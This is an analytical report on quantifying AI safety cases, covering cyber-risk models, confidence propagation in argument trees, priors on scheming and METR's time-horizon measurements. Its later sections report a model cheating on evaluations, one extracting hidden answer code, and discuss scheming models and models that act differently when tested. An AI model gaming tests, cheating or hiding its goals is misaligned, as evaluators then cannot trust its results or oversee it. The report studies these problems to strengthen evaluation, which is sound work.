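The scenarios grade attackers from OC1 (amateur hackers) to OC5 (the top-priority operations of the most capable states). Barrett and colleagues compared the baseline with two levels of AI capability. The first was the best performance when they ran their simulations in October 2025, which they took to be 55% on Cybench and 12.5% on BountyBench. The second was a hypothetical model that could reliably solve every task in both benchmarks.

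| Level | Attack | Expected yearly damage with late-2025 AI, compared with no AI |
|---|---|---|
| OC1 | Phishing | Higher (largest relative rise) |
| OC2 | Data theft with purchased credentials | Higher |
| OC2 | Stealing credentials for sale | Higher |
| OC3 | Denial of service | Higher |
| OC3 | Ransomware against small firms | Higher |
| OC3 | Ransomware against large firms | Lower |
| OC4 | Sabotage of small infrastructure sites | Higher |
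| OC4 | Sabotage of large infrastructure sites | Higher |
| OC5 | Espionage | Lower |

Human experts estimated the effect of AI for only one scenario, ransomware against small firms. The team approached 43 cybersecurity specialists, and nine took part. Each had to make 50 sets of estimates, for ten factors at five levels of capability, and then reconsider them in a second round.

The nine experts disagreed far more about quantities, such as the number of attackers, than about probabilities, and their disagreement about quantities grew as the hypothetical AI became more capable. An expert far from the group's average should usually give a wide range, because the others may know something that expert doesn't. But the correlation between an expert's distance from the average and the width of their range averaged only 0.38 and ranged from 0.08 to 0.8. Nobody knows who was right, but some of the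 experts were probably overconfident. A method that relies on an upper bound is especially vulnerable to overconfidence, because ranges that are too narrow lower the bound directly.

For the other eight scenarios, the team used a language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, to play five cybersecurity experts with different backgrounds. One human expert checked the answers for implausible values. On the ransomware scenario, which both groups estimated, the language model's probabilities were within 6% of the human ones on average, but its quantities were often lower, by up to 70%. If the number of attackers, the number of attempts and the damage were all 70% too low, their product would be 97% too low. The human experts' estimates of the increase in total risk were much larger than the model's, in places more than ten times as large. The language model's answers also differed less from one another.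 Eight of the nine scenarios therefore depend on a language model whose estimates were lower and less varied than the human experts' in the only direct comparison.

The two apparent reductions in risk need similar caution. The reason given in the language model's explanations was that AI tools of the time could mislead skilled attackers or slow them down. But Barrett and colleagues identify a second cause, which is that the language model often replaced a wide, skewed baseline distribution with a narrower, more symmetrical one that has a lower mean. In the simplified example, narrowing each factor's 90% range from a factor of 2 to a factor of 1.5 either way lowers the mean from 57 to 45 units, even though the medians stay the same. An analyst could mistake this for a 21% fall in risk. A developer who compares risk with and without AI should therefore check that both sets of estimates treat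 uncertainty in the same way.

### What drives the increase, and what drives the uncertainty

To find out which factors accounted for the change in risk, the team used Shapley values, a method from game theory for dividing a joint result among its contributors. For a product of factors, the calculation reduces to logarithms:

share of factor i = ln(Uᵢ ÷ Bᵢ) ÷ Σ |ln(Uⱼ ÷ Bⱼ)|

U is the factor's mean with AI, and B is its mean without AI. If AI doubled the number of attackers, quadrupled the chance of success and changed nothing else, the number of attackers would have a share of one third and the chance of success a share of two thirds.

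No factor had the most influence in every scenario, and the number of attempts per attacker never had the most in any. The most influential factors also changed with AI capability. In the scenario with human estimates, late-2025 AI raised the chance of success mostly through privilege escalation (gaining administrator rights on a victim's system), while lateral movement (spreading from one machine to others) contributed little. With AI that could solve every benchmark task, the steps contributed more evenly and lateral movement became important. A developer who fixed lateral movement at its default because it hardly mattered for one model would have to test it again for the next.

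A factor can raise the risk without being uncertain, or be very uncertain without raising it. The team therefore measured uncertainty separately, with Borgonovo's delta index. For a factor X and total risk Y, the index is usually written

δ = ½ E[∫ |f(y) − f(y | X)| dy]

The integral measures how far the distribution of total risk shifts once the value of X is known, and E averages this shift over the possible values of X. An index of 0 means that knowing X never changes the distribution. Delta measures changes in the whole distribution, while a Sobol index measures only variance, so delta is useful for results with long tails.

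Barrett and colleagues found that no single factor could explain the distribution of total risk and concluded that all four contributed similarly to the uncertainty. That conclusion does not follow, because one factor can matter twice as much as another without explaining the whole distribution. The finding does mean that a developer could not resolve the uncertainty in total risk by studying one factor, such as the number of attackers, and leaving the rest at their defaults. The spread of total risk also widened in almost every scenario as AI became more capable, so a safety case that relied on an upper bound would lose margin faster than the change in its central estimate would indicate.

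### The independence assumption

SaferAI's models allow for some dependence. Each step's chance of success is conditional on the step before, and both benchmarks influence several factors at once. But after the simulation selects an expert and a capability level, it draws the number of attackers, the number of attempts, the chance of success and the damage independently. SaferAI acknowledges in its methodology that this independence is doubtful, since more people would probably attempt an attack that was more likely to succeed.

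Statisticians can represent such links with a copula, a function that describes how quantities vary together while leaving each one's distribution unchanged. Touzet and colleagues, who include most of the methodology's authors, recommend copulas and other methods that account for dependence, and criticise published work on AI risk for neglecting it. The cyber models omit copulas for simplicity. SaferAI's researchers have also replied to critics that a copula adds parameters that someone must estimate. The experts already have a heavy workload, and poor estimates of dependence might do more harm than good.

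That is a reasonable objection to asking for more estimates. Four factors form six pairs, so asking about every pair at five levels of capability would add 30 questions for each expert. It is a weaker reason for reporting only the independent case, because an analyst can set the correlation to 0, 0.5 and 1 without consulting anyone, as in the table for the simplified example, and report whether the verdict changes. If it does, the experts need to answer only one more question, whether the true correlation could plausibly exceed the break-even value.

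### What takes the place of a validated code?

The table compares the nuclear procedure with SaferAI's.

| Nuclear step | Counterpart in SaferAI's cyber models | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Rank the phenomena | Select scenarios and attack steps with expert advice | The selection favours attacks that have happened before |
| Validate the code against experiments | Review by experts and comparison of estimators | Nobody has compared the results with real incidents |
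| Base distributions on test data | Fit distributions to experts' ranges | Experts may be overconfident |
| Propagate the uncertainty | Monte Carlo simulation | The main factors are drawn independently |
| Compare an upper bound with a limit | None | The team did not set a limit |

Validation is the largest gap. Barrett and colleagues acknowledge that there are no objective data linking a benchmark score to a change in real attacks, which is why they rely on experts. To test their review process, they falsified three of the 12 probabilities in one model, for example lowering the chance that attackers could collect a victim's files from 90% to 25%. They rewrote the reasons to match and sent the model to a cybersecurity expert, who objected to all three changes. This is mildly encouraging, but the test involved only one reviewer, whom the team had warned that some values might be false. The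 team also found that the language model gave similar answers when they switched between the two benchmarks. Such checks can reveal carelessness or inconsistency, but as acknowledged in the methodology, two methods can agree and both be wrong.

Nuclear engineers test their codes against measurements of the process they want to predict. The methodology proposes two comparable tests for AI. Researchers could register predictions before studies that measure how much AI helps people with cyber tasks. They could also compare forecasts with records from security companies. One of SaferAI's models predicts that once AI can solve all of BountyBench, there will be a substantial increase in double-extortion ransomware, in which attackers encrypt and steal data. The team expects the increase to be large enough for security companies to notice.

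Even a successful test might not stay valid for long, because attackers and defenders change their behaviour in response to each other, whereas water boils the same way after engineers publish an equation for it. The cyber models hold defences constant, and critics dispute whether such models leave out considerations that would change the result.

The upper bound also has a different meaning, because SaferAI's distributions describe uncertainty about average yearly damage, not how much damage varies from year to year. In the simplified example, the assistant with its safeguards leads to expected damage of 140 units a year, from 10 attempts that each have a 1.4% chance of success. If the attempts are independent, about 87% of years have no damage, and the rest have at least 1,000 units each. A 95% upper bound on the average would therefore not be a level that damage stays below in 95% of years.

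Separating the two kinds of uncertainty requires a nested simulation, in which an outer loop samples the uncertain averages and an inner loop samples the events of a single year. The methodology mentions this option but leaves it out to keep the models simple. It also says that its estimates probably understate total risk where rare disasters account for much of the harm, and recommends modelling those disasters separately. The PERT distribution adds to the understatement because it assigns no probability to damage above its upper bound.

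Barrett and colleagues advise against using their exact numbers for decisions. They also assume that attackers have unrestricted access to the AI, so a developer who relied on safeguards would have to add a factor for the chance that attackers get past them. Touzet and colleagues suggest a more limited role for risk models, as some of the evidence for a safety case.

A developer does not have to treat every input the same way. Nuclear analysts often run a realistic code with uncertain physical inputs while still assuming that an important piece of emergency equipment fails. An AI developer could likewise use measured distributions for quantities it can test, such as how long skilled red teamers take to evade a safeguard, and conservative values for those it cannot, such as the number of future attackers. The resulting bound would have no exact probability, because some of its inputs would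 be deliberately pessimistic, but a reviewer could still see which inputs were measured and which were chosen conservatively.

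## Testing the confidence levels in the argument

A careful risk calculation will persuade a reviewer only if the reviewer also believes that the red team was skilled enough, that the graders scored the answers correctly and that nobody overlooked a threat. Safety case authors can attach a confidence level to each of these claims, combine the levels into one for the top-level claim, then vary them to see which doubts would lower it most.

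### How confidence passes up an argument tree

The argument in a safety case usually forms a tree that runs from the top-level claim through narrower claims to the evidence. *Enhancing Sensitivity Analysis in a Safety Case Argument* (Hobbs, Joyce and Lapenna, 2025) attaches two numbers to each item of evidence. The first, x, is the confidence that the evidence is correct. The second, v, is the link strength, which measures how strongly the evidence, if correct, would support the claim.

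When each item supports the claim by itself, the analyst combines them with a formula called a noisy-OR:

P(claim) = 1 − (1 − k) × Π(1 − xᵢvᵢ)

The formula multiplies together the doubts left by each item of evidence. The leakage, k, is confidence in the claim that does not come from any of the evidence.

When the claim needs every subclaim to be true, the analyst uses a noisy-AND:

P(claim) = (1 − k) × Π[1 − (1 − xᵢ)vᵢ]

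In this formula k is the doubt that would remain even if every subclaim were certain. For example, a team has dealt with a system's hazards only if it has identified them all and mitigated each one. If both links have full strength and k is 0.1, a team that is 95% confident it has identified every hazard and 90% confident it has mitigated each one should have a confidence of 0.9 × 0.95 × 0.9, or about 77%, in the claim.

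Hobbs and his co-authors illustrate the noisy-OR with a claim that a complex algorithm is correct. They are 90% confident that the testers ran and recorded the tests properly, but the link strength is only 17%, because no finite set of tests covers everything the algorithm might encounter. There is also a formal proof, which would settle the matter if it were right (a link strength of 100%). Nobody has reviewed it yet, so confidence in it is 50%. With no leakage, the result is

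P = 1 − (1 − 0.9 × 0.17) × (1 − 0.5 × 1) = 1 − 0.847 × 0.5 = 0.58

The table shows what happens when an analyst changes one of these values.

| Change | Confidence that the algorithm is correct |
|---|---|
| None | 58% |
| Confidence in the tests rises from 90% to 100% | 59% |
| Confidence in the proof rises from 50% to 90% | 92% |
| Link strength of the tests rises from 17% to 50% | 73% |
| Leakage rises from 0 to 20% | 66% |

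The team should review the proof first, because an extra percentage point of confidence in it adds 0.85 points to the result, ten times as much as an extra point of confidence in the tests. This ranking doesn't depend on the exact figure of 17%, because it would reverse only if the link strength of the tests exceeded 71%. The last row adds eight points without any new evidence, so a reviewer should ask where the leakage came from.

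### One approver, many branches

The formulas treat each item of evidence as a separate source of doubt. Hobbs and colleagues began their work after learning of a safety case for which this was wrong. After it was issued, its authors found that a piece of test equipment had been out of calibration, which cast doubt on every test that had used it, in many branches of the tree.

Varying one item at a time cannot reveal a weakness that several items share. Suppose a top-level claim needs five subclaims, and two verification reports support each subclaim. The developer has 95% confidence in every report, all links have full strength and there is no leakage. Confidence in each subclaim is 1 − 0.05² = 99.75%, and confidence in the top-level claim is 0.9975⁵ = 98.8%. Cutting confidence in any one report to 50% lowers the top-level figure only to 96.5%, because the other report in the pair makes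 up for most of the loss. If the same person approved all ten reports and was careless, all ten fall to 50% together and the top-level figure drops to 24%. That is a fall of 75 points, whereas the ten separate losses add up to only 22.

Hobbs and his co-authors looked for such shared causes by recording who produced and approved each item of evidence, when, and with what equipment. They then wrote a program to search the records for suspicious patterns. Their example is a safety case for a non-AI train-control system, with 58 claims and 42 items of evidence. The system reads the train's speed and position, compares them with the distance the train is allowed to travel, and applies power or brakes. An independent monitor stops the train if a command looks unsafe.

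The program detected that an approver had signed off a 29-page verification report less than three hours after receiving it. It found her other approvals, lowered confidence in all of them and recalculated the tree. Confidence in the top-level claim fell by 67.68% because she had approved almost all the verification reports.

The warning was not very strong evidence of carelessness. Three hours for 29 pages is about six minutes a page, which many reviewers would consider adequate. But the safety case's dependence on one person would be worth knowing about even if she had taken a week. The developer could have a second engineer check a sample of her approvals before relying on them.

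The method finds only the shared causes that somebody has thought to record, and the list of possible causes could be endless. Hobbs and his co-authors also found it tedious to enter the records by hand, and they point out that an approver could defeat the timing check by leaving a report unread for two days before signing it.

Several pieces of evidence in an AI safety case can be wrong for the same reason. For example, one judge model may grade every evaluation, or a model that behaves differently when it recognises a test could undermine every test of its behaviour. An analyst can test how much either problem would affect the argument by lowering confidence in all the affected evidence together.

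### Eliciting confidence in a cyber safety case

Barrett and colleagues tested how well numerical confidence works for frontier AI, using the cyber argument from the first section. They followed Assurance 2.0, a method that leaves calculating probabilities until last. The argument's author first shows that it is logically sound. Critics then look for defeaters, which are specific reasons to doubt a claim, a piece of evidence or a step in the reasoning. The author has to refute each defeater, change the system or the argument to deal with it, or show that the remaining risk is acceptable.

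Some of the probabilities require a forecast. For example, one claim in the argument is that the company will take its AI system offline within a day of the safety case failing, and no test can establish what executives will do under commercial pressure. Such forecasts are usually made with the Delphi method, in which experts give estimates, see a summary of everyone's answers and revise their own. Barrett and his co-authors had no access to human experts, so they used 50 copies of GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, and assigned them 40 professional roles, such as economist or policy analyst. The copies answered for up to five rounds, stopping early if the standard deviation of their answers fell below ten percentage points. The final figure gave more weight to copies whose answers had changed least between rounds.

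On 100 forecasting questions whose outcomes were already known, the panel was better calibrated than the human forecasters on Metaculus. The team then asked it about eight defeaters in a published template for the cyber argument. It gave a 71% chance that cyber risks would outpace monitoring, 67% that developers would have incentives not to shut a system down, and 19% that a model would scheme to get around fine-tuning. Each answer varied little across ten runs, with standard deviations of four to seven percentage points.

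That consistency makes the numbers reproducible, as Barrett and his co-authors intended, but it is weak evidence that the numbers are right. Fifty copies of one model share the same training and probably the same mistakes, so their agreement has the same weakness as ten reports approved by one person. Seven of the eight answers also lay between 62% and 73%, which suggests that the panel could hardly distinguish between the doubts. The panel's performance on general forecasting questions may be a poor guide to its accuracy on questions about an AI company's internal conduct.

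The team then combined invented confidence levels for the part of the argument that claims the company can detect a new type of attack and take the AI offline within seven days. The company would have to detect the attack within one day, revise the safety case within the next five and shut the system down within one more. The seven components had confidence levels between 60% and 90%, and multiplying these gave 17% for the whole claim. A more cautious rule, which adds up the doubt about each component and subtracts the total from one, gave zero.

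Barrett and his co-authors give several reasons why such numbers are hard to use. Many of the inputs are subjective. Adding a relevant but slightly uncertain claim always lowers the result, so a thorough safety case can score worse than a careless one. Assurance 2.0 lets an assessor compensate by adjusting the result by hand, but this makes the result more subjective. The argument also relies on monitoring to catch new types of attack, so the assessor has to estimate the risk that monitoring will fail against attacks that nobody can yet describe.

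### The rule for combining claims is a default too

Bloomfield and Rushby, who developed the method, no longer recommend either of these rules for general use (*Quantifying Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Arguments*, 2025). Both rules give low values and depend little on how the argument works. Bloomfield and Rushby now choose a rule based on how the subclaims are related. The table shows their results for three subclaims with confidence levels of 90%, 85% and 80%.

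| Relationship between the subclaims | Rule | Confidence in the parent claim |
|---|---|---|
| All needed, dependence unknown | Subtract the sum of the doubts from 1 | 55% |
| All needed, independent | Multiply the confidence levels | 61% |
| All needed, each building on the last | Multiply conditional confidence levels | 76% |
| Each covers a separate, equally important part of the problem | Take the average | 85% |
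| All address the same doubts | Take the highest | 90% |
| Each removes doubts independently of the others | Multiply the doubts and subtract from 1 | 99.7% |

The third row uses two extra estimates, 89% for the second subclaim if the first is true and 95% for the third if the first two are true. The second row is the noisy-AND and the last row is the noisy-OR, both with full-strength links and no leakage.

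Raising the weakest subclaim from 80% to 90% would lift the second row from 61% to 69%, while choosing a different row can change the result by more than 40 percentage points. An analyst who varies only the confidence levels would therefore miss the choice that affects the result most. For the seven-day claim, Bloomfield and Rushby conclude that multiplication was the right rule, because each step already assumes that the previous one succeeded.

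The rule that multiplies doubts needs the most justification, since it gives the highest result. Two subclaims with 49% confidence each would give 74% under this rule. The correct figure could be anywhere from 49%, if the subclaims address the same doubts, to 98%, if they address entirely different ones.

Bloomfield and Rushby account for this by multiplying the result by the assessor's confidence that the evidence is diverse. In their example, testing gives 95% confidence that a program contains no unreachable code, and a separate analysis of the code gives 90%. Together they give 99.5%, but with 90% confidence in their diversity the result falls to 89.5%. That is lower than the 95% from testing alone, although the second analysis can't have made the testing worse. A less severe approach is to assume that the code analysis adds nothing if the two methods are not diverse. Confidence would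 then be 0.9 × 99.5% + 0.1 × 95%, or about 99%.

### Which doubts to investigate first

A developer with limited time has to decide which defeaters to investigate first. Barrett and colleagues recommend starting with any that threaten the logic of the argument, followed by those that would force the largest changes to the system or the safety case. They rank the rest by a score:

score = (w₁ × probability + w₂ × impact) ÷ (w₃ × effort)

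The probability is the chance that the doubt proves justified. The impact is how much confidence in the top claim would rise if the developer refuted the doubt, and the effort is a subjective rating from 0 to 1. The weights, w, reflect the developer's priorities and equal 1 by default.

Two doubts about the seven-day claim can be compared by score, which is probability plus impact, divided by effort. The first doubt is that attacks can go unnoticed for weeks, and its score is (0.75 + 0.08) ÷ 0.6 = 1.38. The second is that managers under pressure will not follow the shutdown procedure, and its score is (0.65 + 0.03) ÷ 0.8 = 0.85. The developer should therefore investigate detection first.

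Barrett and his co-authors recommend a sensitivity analysis of the weights, but no positive weights could reverse this ranking, because the doubt about detection is more probable, has more impact and takes less effort to investigate. The weights could matter if there were a third doubt with a probability of 0.2, an impact of 0.5 and the same effort as the doubt about detection. With equal weights, this hypothetical doubt scores 1.17 and comes second, but it comes first if the weight on impact rises above 1.31. Because the formula adds probability to impact instead of multiplying them, it may rank an unlikely doubt that could ruin the safety case below a likely one that would have little effect on it.

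### The prior probability as a default

The confidence that evidence justifies also depends on how likely the claim seemed beforehand (its prior probability). Two developers might each report 95% confidence in a claim. If the first started at 90% and the second at 50%, the first developer's evidence only about doubled the odds, from 9:1 to 19:1, while the second's multiplied them by 19. A reviewer who starts at 50% and accepts the first developer's evidence would be only 68% confident.

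Bayes' theorem gives the general rule:

odds after the evidence = odds before × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is how many times more probable the evidence would be if the claim were true than if it were false.

The prior probability has a large effect on claims about scheming, in which a model pursues its own goals while hiding them from its developers. In 2025 one AI safety researcher argued that companies would probably be unable to make high-assurance safety cases if AI surpassing the best human experts arrived within four years. The researcher suggested a limit of 0.25% on the chance of existential catastrophe over a company's lifetime. If the model's design, its behaviour and experiments on deliberately misaligned models all gave reassuring results, the researcher could imagine lowering the probability of scheming to about 3%, but put the chance of such results at only about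 15%. Lowering the probability from 3% to 0.25% would take further evidence about 12 times as likely if the model is not scheming as if it is.

The table varies the probability of scheming before this further evidence.

| Probability of scheming before the further evidence | Likelihood ratio needed to reach 0.25% | Probability after evidence of 13 to 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 4 to 1 | 0.08% |
| 3% | 12 to 1 | 0.24% |
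| 10% | 44 to 1 | 0.85% |
| 20% | 100 to 1 | 1.9% |
| 50% | 399 to 1 | 7.1% |

Evidence of 13 to 1 meets the limit only if the starting probability is no higher than about 3.2%, so the 3% default leaves almost no margin. A critic who started at 10% could accept every test result and still reject the safety case. The result also depends on the limit. If it were 1%, which the researcher also found defensible, a developer starting at 3% would need evidence of only about 3 to 1.

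Likelihood ratios multiply only if the pieces of evidence are independent of each other, given the truth or falsity of the claim. Two independent tests with ratios of 4 to 1 give 16 to 1 together, which would be enough to lower a probability of 3% to below 0.25%. If a scheming model could pass the second test with the same trick it used on the first, the pair would still give only 4 to 1 and leave a probability of 0.77%.

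A developer can also try to show that its safeguards would prevent a catastrophe even if the model were scheming. Starting from 3%, the safeguards would have to prevent 11 out of 12 catastrophes that scheming would otherwise cause. The researcher thought there was perhaps a 40% chance that a company couldn't achieve even a tenfold reduction without becoming uncompetitive. Another option is an inability argument like Google DeepMind's. A developer that relies on a low prior should report both the prior and its break-even value.

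### The case against numerical confidence, and the reply

In a review for NASA, *An Investigation of Proposed Techniques for Quantifying Confidence in Assurance Arguments*, Graydon and Holloway (2016) examined 12 methods. The methods' inventors had mostly supported them with a worked example that gave a plausible answer, rather than with experiments or historical data. Graydon and Holloway looked for similar examples that gave implausible answers and found them for nine of the methods. They concluded that such methods needed further validation before anyone used them to help decide whether a critical system was ready for service. They found no counterexample to an earlier noisy-OR and noisy-AND method that Hobbs had co-written, but this does not validate it.

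Barrett and colleagues cite interviews with 19 people who work on safety cases, of whom 13 had a negative view of numerical confidence and only one a positive view. Earlier research had also identified the extra effort these methods take as a barrier to adoption. *A Scalability Analysis of Quantitative Confidence Assessment Methods for Assurance Cases* (Diemert and Weber, 2026) models how that effort grows with the size of the argument.

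Bloomfield and Rushby reply that words can mislead as badly as numbers. Before the Bay of Pigs invasion, officials interpreted the phrase "fair chance" in different ways. Bloomfield and Rushby concede that misplaced trust in numbers contributed to the Challenger disaster, where, despite engineers' concerns about the seals, managers relied on risk estimates that understated the uncertainty. They start their own calculations only after the argument has passed a logical review, and they consider the relationships between the values more important than the values themselves. Hobbs and colleagues likewise treat confidence levels as starting points and rely on ratios, such as the percentage by which confidence falls.

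Ratios remove some of the arbitrariness. In the invented tree with ten reports, doubting all of them lowers top-level confidence by 76%. If the developer had started with 80% confidence in each report instead of 95%, the fall would still be 71%. But the ratio depends heavily on how severe the doubt is. Lowering confidence in every report from 95% to 70%, instead of to 50%, reduces top-level confidence by only 37%. Hobbs and his co-authors do not state how far their program lowered each doubted approval, so the 67.68% is hard to interpret, and its two decimal places suggest more precision than it has.

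An example from Bloomfield and Rushby shows that a wrong input can change the size of an improvement without changing the advice it supports. They model a program whose tests rely on an oracle, the procedure that decides whether each output is correct. In their results, a faulty program passes its tests 33% of the time. Requiring an easily tested specification improves the oracle and reduces this to 13%. However, the inputs printed in their report give about 14% and 8%. The published figures follow if a faulty program with a bad oracle passes 86% of the time, but their table gives 30%. With the printed inputs, the improvement is a factor of 1.8 instead of 2.5, which still supports the advice to check the oracle.

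A comparison like this can help a developer decide what to work on next but, like a ranking of models, it can't show that a system meets an absolute limit. Barrett and his co-authors suggest including the probability in the claim, for example by claiming that cyber misuse has at most a stated percentage chance of causing losses above a stated sum. The developer would then have to support that figure with evidence specific to the system, instead of calculating it from general rules for combining confidence levels.

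## Structural uncertainty: when the model itself is the default

A model's equations are default assumptions, just as its input values are, but they stay the same when an analyst sweeps the inputs. If the equations leave out something important or combine the inputs in the wrong way, every run repeats the error.

### What a sweep cannot vary

The simplified example assumes that the assistant does not change the number of misuse attempts, and its break-even value for that number is 25 a year. But suppose the assistant attracts new attackers, so that there are 10 attempts a year without it and 15 with it. The added risk is then

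U = 1,000 × (15 × 0.014 − 10 × 0.01) = 110 units

and the safety case fails. An analyst who enters 15 in the original equation gets only 60 units, because the five extra attempts then count in both worlds. The real break-even value is just over 14 attempts.

Omitting a variable from a model in effect fixes it at one value, here an increase of zero. A sensitivity analysis can vary only the quantities in the model, so it will show no sensitivity to the omitted variable, however much it matters in reality.

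The model in this example omits the assistant's effect on the number of attackers. A model can also have the right variables but the wrong functional form. Two safeguards that each block 90% of harmful requests let 1% through if they fail independently, but 10% if the same requests defeat both. Varying the two blocking rates doesn't show which equation applies.

Scoring and aggregation rules are easier to miss because they are applied before the equations. Scoring rules determine what counts as a success, and aggregation rules determine how to combine several measurements or opinions into one number. Changing the judge in the audit of GPT-5.5 changed a scoring rule, and choosing between multiplying and averaging confidence levels meant choosing an aggregation rule.

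### Adding time to a model of AI catastrophe

An earlier analysis by a health economics modeller shows how much a model's structure can matter when the probabilities stay the same. It starts from Joseph Carlsmith's 2021 model, in which an AI catastrophe requires six steps and the total risk is the product of their probabilities. The modeller objected that this leaves out time. If researchers find a reliable way to align AI with human intentions before a catastrophe happens, they prevent it.

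The new model kept Carlsmith's steps but used them to simulate which of three events would happen first: a catastrophe caused by out-of-control AI, a solution to alignment, or an unrelated disaster such as a pandemic or nuclear war. The modeller took probabilities and dates from a 2022 survey of people interested in AI risk, ran the simulation thousands of times with dates drawn from the answers, and recorded which event came first.

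The median respondent expected a catastrophe between 2054 and 2057 and a solution in 2060, so a model that used only the medians would always have the solution arrive too late. But about 20% of the responses put the solution first. Including these responses and unrelated disasters in the model reduced the estimated risk of an out-of-control AI catastrophe from 9.8% to 6.7%. The modeller had fixed the probability of each step at its average, so this reduction of about a third came from the change in the model's structure.

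The 6.7% figure is not clearly better than 9.8%. Respondents may already have allowed for a timely solution when they gave their probabilities, in which case the new model counts it twice. Some of the reduction also came from other disasters happening first, which is not reassuring. The modeller acknowledged that the race treats alignment as a single event that removes all the risk, and that Carlsmith's simpler model does not need that assumption.

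Nate Soares had raised a different structural objection to Carlsmith's model: catastrophe might be the default, and safety might need several things to go right. To use invented numbers, if catastrophe requires six steps with a 70% chance each, its probability is 12%, but if safety requires six such steps, the probability of catastrophe is 88%. No reasonable adjustment to the 70% would make these results agree, so people who disagree about the structure gain little from refining the probabilities.

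### Time horizons and their use in a safety case

The most detailed public tests of structure in AI evaluation come from METR, a Berkeley non-profit that measures what AI systems can do. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines a time horizon as the length of task, in human working time, that a model is predicted to complete with a given reliability. A model with a 50% horizon of two hours should succeed half the time on tasks that take a skilled person two hours, though the model usually works much faster.

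METR pays professionals to complete tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and records how long they take. It then has the AI model attempt each task several times and fits a curve to the results:

p = 1 ÷ (1 + exp[−β(ln h − ln t)])

Here p is the chance of success on a task of length t, h is the 50% horizon, and β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. On this curve, the 80% horizon is h × (1/4)^(1/β).

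A developer could use a time horizon in an inability argument by claiming that a dangerous project would take far longer than any task the model can reliably complete. METR reasoned similarly about OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. It estimated a 50% horizon of 2 hours 42 minutes, with a range of 75 to 350 minutes, and judged the model a low-risk improvement in line with the existing trend. The judgement also depended on there being no risk-critical changes to the model's architecture, training incentives, tools or access.

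### Rival curves for the same results

Until 3 March 2026, METR's software mistakenly penalised steep curves, which made every fitted curve slightly too shallow. The strongest models pass most of the available tasks, and a shallower curve takes longer to fall to 50%, so the mistake inflated their horizons. Correcting it reduced recent models' 50% horizons by up to 20%.

The mistake raised the question of what else might depend on the analysis, and later that month METR (2026) published tests of its other modelling choices. The tests focused on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, which then had the longest horizon. One test changed the data so that Opus 4.6 passed every task shorter than 15 minutes. Although this improved the model's record, its 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to nine. The standard curve predicts near-certain success on very easy tasks, so a few careless failures on them make it shallower,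 and a shallower curve reaches 50% at a longer task length.

The effect would be larger at lower success rates, which can matter more for safety because an attacker who can try ten times may need only a 10% chance per attempt. Extending METR's curve for Opus 4.6 puts its 10% horizon at roughly 480 hours, whereas the curve for the improved record puts it below 100 hours. Both numbers are extrapolations, because the suite has no tasks longer than 30 hours.

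METR also fitted 11 alternative curves, including some that allow occasional failures on easy tasks and some that follow the data without assuming a fixed shape. It repeatedly left out one family of similar tasks, fitted each curve to the rest and checked how well the curve predicted results on the omitted family. A version with the same slope for every AI model predicted best, but several others did about as well as the original. The table shows how the curve and other choices affected the estimate for Opus 4.6.

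| Analysis | 50% horizon of Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|
| Standard curve | 12 hours |
| Alternative curves | As low as about 8 hours |
| Adjusting for errors in the estimated length of tasks | 7 hours 38 minutes |
| Leaving out tasks that are publicly available | 7 hours 11 minutes |
| Leaving out public tasks and adjusting for errors in length | 5 hours 20 minutes |

The adjustment for errors is highly uncertain. METR added more noise to the task lengths, measured how the horizon changed, and extrapolated back to zero noise. Leaving out public tasks lowered the horizon almost entirely because it removed a handful of machine-learning tasks on which Opus 4.6 did very well. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained the model on those tasks.

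METR found that reasonable analytical choices generally kept the result within its confidence interval. But *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) pointed out that this interval ran from 5 to 66 hours. An estimate could therefore fall by more than half and remain inside it. METR calculates the interval by resampling the tasks and refitting the same curve, so it captures luck in the choice of tasks rather than the effect of choosing a different curve. METR considers the choice of tasks a larger source of uncertainty than the analysis. Still, a different curve would have its own interval, whose lower end could be below five hours.

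All the alternative curves assume that human working time determines how hard a task is for AI. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) relaxed this assumption by using data from 228 tasks and 26 AI systems to estimate how human time translates into difficulty. Difficulty barely increased between two-minute and 30-minute tasks but rose steadily outside that range. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. Fithian's estimates also predicted held-out results better.

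Although some rival analyses lower the estimates, at least one raises them. METR ignores failed human attempts when it calculates how long a task takes, partly because people often failed for irrelevant reasons. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that accounting for those failures raised the horizons by 28% to 47%. The doubling time of the best models' horizons changed by less than 10% in every variation. A forecaster can therefore have more confidence in the trend than in any one model's horizon, but an inability argument depends on the horizon.

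Even the trend rests on an untested assumption. If METR's strongest human testers tended to attempt the hardest tasks, the recorded times for those tasks would be too short and the doubling time could change. The evidence is weakest for the longest tasks. When METR released the current suite in January, it had measured human times for only five of the 31 tasks lasting eight hours or more and used estimates for the rest (METR, 2026).

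### Three ways to score a cheating model

In June 2026, METR (2026) evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and detected more cheating than in any other public model it had tested with the same software. METR defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using methods the task forbids. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. The table compares METR's results with an invented safety limit of 50 hours.

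| Treatment of cheating attempts | 50% horizon | 95% confidence interval | Below 50 hours? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (METR's standard rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours | Yes, including the upper end |
| Discard | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours | No |
| Count as successes | Over 270 hours | Not stated | No |

The same attempts by the same model therefore pass comfortably or fail badly, depending on the row. If a developer reported only the first row and its interval, readers would not know about the other two.

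Each rule for scoring cheating assumes something about what would have happened if the model had not cheated. Counting cheating as failure assumes that the model couldn't have solved the task honestly, which understates its ability if it only took a shortcut. Counting cheating as success assumes that it could have. Discarding the attempts left METR with no data on several of the long tasks that are most useful for measuring a strong model. It also biases the result upwards if the model cheats mainly when it is stuck.

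The right rule for scoring cheating depends on the claim. If the claim is that the model cannot complete long projects that require genuine solutions, counting cheating as failure is a reasonable starting point. An argument that the model cannot carry out cyber attacks would need further justification to use the same rule, because breaking into a test environment is evidence of the relevant skill. Fixing the exploited bugs and rerunning the tasks would be more informative than arguing about the rule. METR notes that the wording of prompts and instructions can also affect how often a model cheats.

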